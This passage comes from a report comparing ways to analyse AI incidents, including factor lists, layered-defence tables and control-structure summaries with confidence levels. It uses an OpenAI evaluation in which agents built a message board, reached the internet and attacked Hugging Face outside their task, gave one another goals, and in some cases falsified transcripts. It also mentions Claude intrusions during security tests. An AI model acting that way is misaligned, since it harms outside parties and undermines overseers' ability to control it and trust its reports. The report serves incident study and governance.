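| The agents' own restraint | Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked anyway |
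| Closed test environment | Agents built a message board and reached the internet |
| Production prompt and harness | OpenAI did not use them for these evaluations |
| Monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations |
| Human response | Staff did not stop the run after an alarm |
| Hugging Face's defences | Agents found working passwords |

A control structure summary lists who was supposed to control what.

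| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe control | What the controller knew or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | Decide whether evaluations may run | Restarted them on 7 July | Did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| On-call responders | Stop dangerous runs | Advised that there was no need to stop | Unknown whether they had heard of the sightings in May |
| Individual agents | Do the task within its limits | Attacked an outside company | Hypothesis: they expected the scorer to check how they got their answers |
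| Agents on the message board | None | Gave one another assignments | Hypothesis: some treated other agents' goals as their own |

### Comparing the four

All four versions fit the published evidence, but each could mislead. Someone who read only the probable cause sentence would not learn that the models tend to attack outside systems when they get stuck. The table of layers presents seven holes as separate, although OpenAI's choices in setting up the evaluations explain several of them. It also implies that any one intact layer would have stopped the attack, which nobody has shown for monitoring or task design. The control structure summary best shows how the failures were connected, but it includes the least certain entries, because the evidence for the agents' beliefs comes from transcripts that some agents had falsified.

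The versions also require different evidence. An investigator could write the probable cause sentence from the timeline alone. Listing the factors takes little more evidence, but justifying their order would require reruns that nobody outside OpenAI can do. To describe the layers, the investigator has to know which defences existed and whether each could have stopped this kind of attack. The control structure summary requires the most evidence, including interviews with the responders, which neither published report contains.

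Blame is easiest to shift in a single-sentence finding. OpenAI could have written, just as accurately, that the probable cause was its agents' pursuit of a passing score by unauthorised means, and the finding would not have mentioned its managers. In a ranked list, a company can shift blame by choosing the ranking rule. Ranking by but-for confidence puts the agents first, while ranking by how quickly somebody could have acted would put the restart first. In the layered format, a company can draw attention to the last layer, which here belongs to the victim. The control structure summary is the hardest to distort because every controller has a row and a missing answer leaves a visible gap, though a company drawing its own diagram could leave out its leaders. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, give some reason to worry about blame-shifting. When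 they sorted responses to AI incidents reported in the press, they had to add a category for "Avoidance & Denial".

The control structure summary is the most useful of the four formats for repairs. It leads to changes such as making sure that whoever restarts an evaluation has seen all earlier warnings, which would also help with very different incidents. Readers of the layers table will tend to patch one hole at a time, which is quicker and a reasonable start. The probable cause sentence supports only one repair, though an important one.

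The factor list is most useful for comparing incidents. Claude's intrusions during security tests and the OpenAI case both involved a test environment that was not fully closed, but Claude had also received false information about its environment. Two lists with shared categories would make both facts easy to see, while two control diagrams would take an afternoon to compare. However, the categories must be specific enough to distinguish different failures. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, which a list with broad categories could record as the same kind of failure.

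Official forms differ in how much structure they require. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Commission's template, which has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework distinguishes between AI as a direct cause and as a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance and human error. Open questions suit an early report, but an analyst who wants to count causes across a thousand incidents will need categories. The analyst will also need a rule for whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which remains unsettled.

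### Adding a measurement and a confidence level

A mixed format could keep the factor list but give each factor a measured propensity and a confidence level. A classification used by the AI Incident Database is a partial precedent, since it marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". In the table below, "possible" means 66 per cent or less, "probable" means more than 66 per cent (ATSB's definition), and "very likely" means more than 90 per cent. The confidence levels are illustrative judgements.

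| Factor | Measurement | Confidence that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sought a passing score outside their tasks | Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack | Very likely |
| OpenAI restarted the evaluations too early | None; the timeline is the evidence | Very likely |
| No production prompt or harness | Compromises up to 100 times as frequent or more, in a preliminary test | Probable |
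| Tasks that no model had solved | 47 times as likely to come up on the board | Probable |
| No monitoring of reasoning | A later test on stored records would have raised an alert over a day before the break-in | Possible |
| Training rewarded cheating | None; would require retraining | Possible |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | None; would require reruns without the other agents' messages | Possible |

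Failure rates with and without the factor were measured only for the missing prompt and harness. The mixed format shows how limited this evidence is, which a plain list would not. It also shows which experiment would fill each gap, so a regulator could use it to decide what to ask for next.

The 100 comes from comparing rates of compromise, and the 47 from comparing how often tasks came up in messages. A reader who overlooks this may conclude that the prompt and harness mattered about twice as much as the unsolved tasks. Managers' decisions usually have no failure rate, so sorting the table by measured effect would put them at the bottom, which sorting by confidence avoids.

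The format works much better for a failure that an investigator can rerun. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays in 80 of 1,000 runs with the vague instruction about promises and in 10 of 1,000 without it. The 95 per cent intervals are about 6.4 to 9.9 per cent and 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Even with the least favourable end of each, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability that the instruction was necessary is

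$$1-\frac{1.83}{6.4}\approx 0.71$$

which is still above 66 per cent. The investigator can therefore write "probable" on the strength of a calculation that anyone can check, and would need a personal judgement only for factors without such a measurement.

We don't know whether a confidence column would make investigators agree more. An experiment designed like the Uber one could test this. Thirty investigators could receive the same logs and rerun results, assign a confidence level to each factor, and repeat the exercise four weeks later. They would probably agree well on the vague instruction, because they only have to compare a number with a threshold. On a decision such as restarting the evaluations, they might agree no better than the analysts of the Uber crash did.
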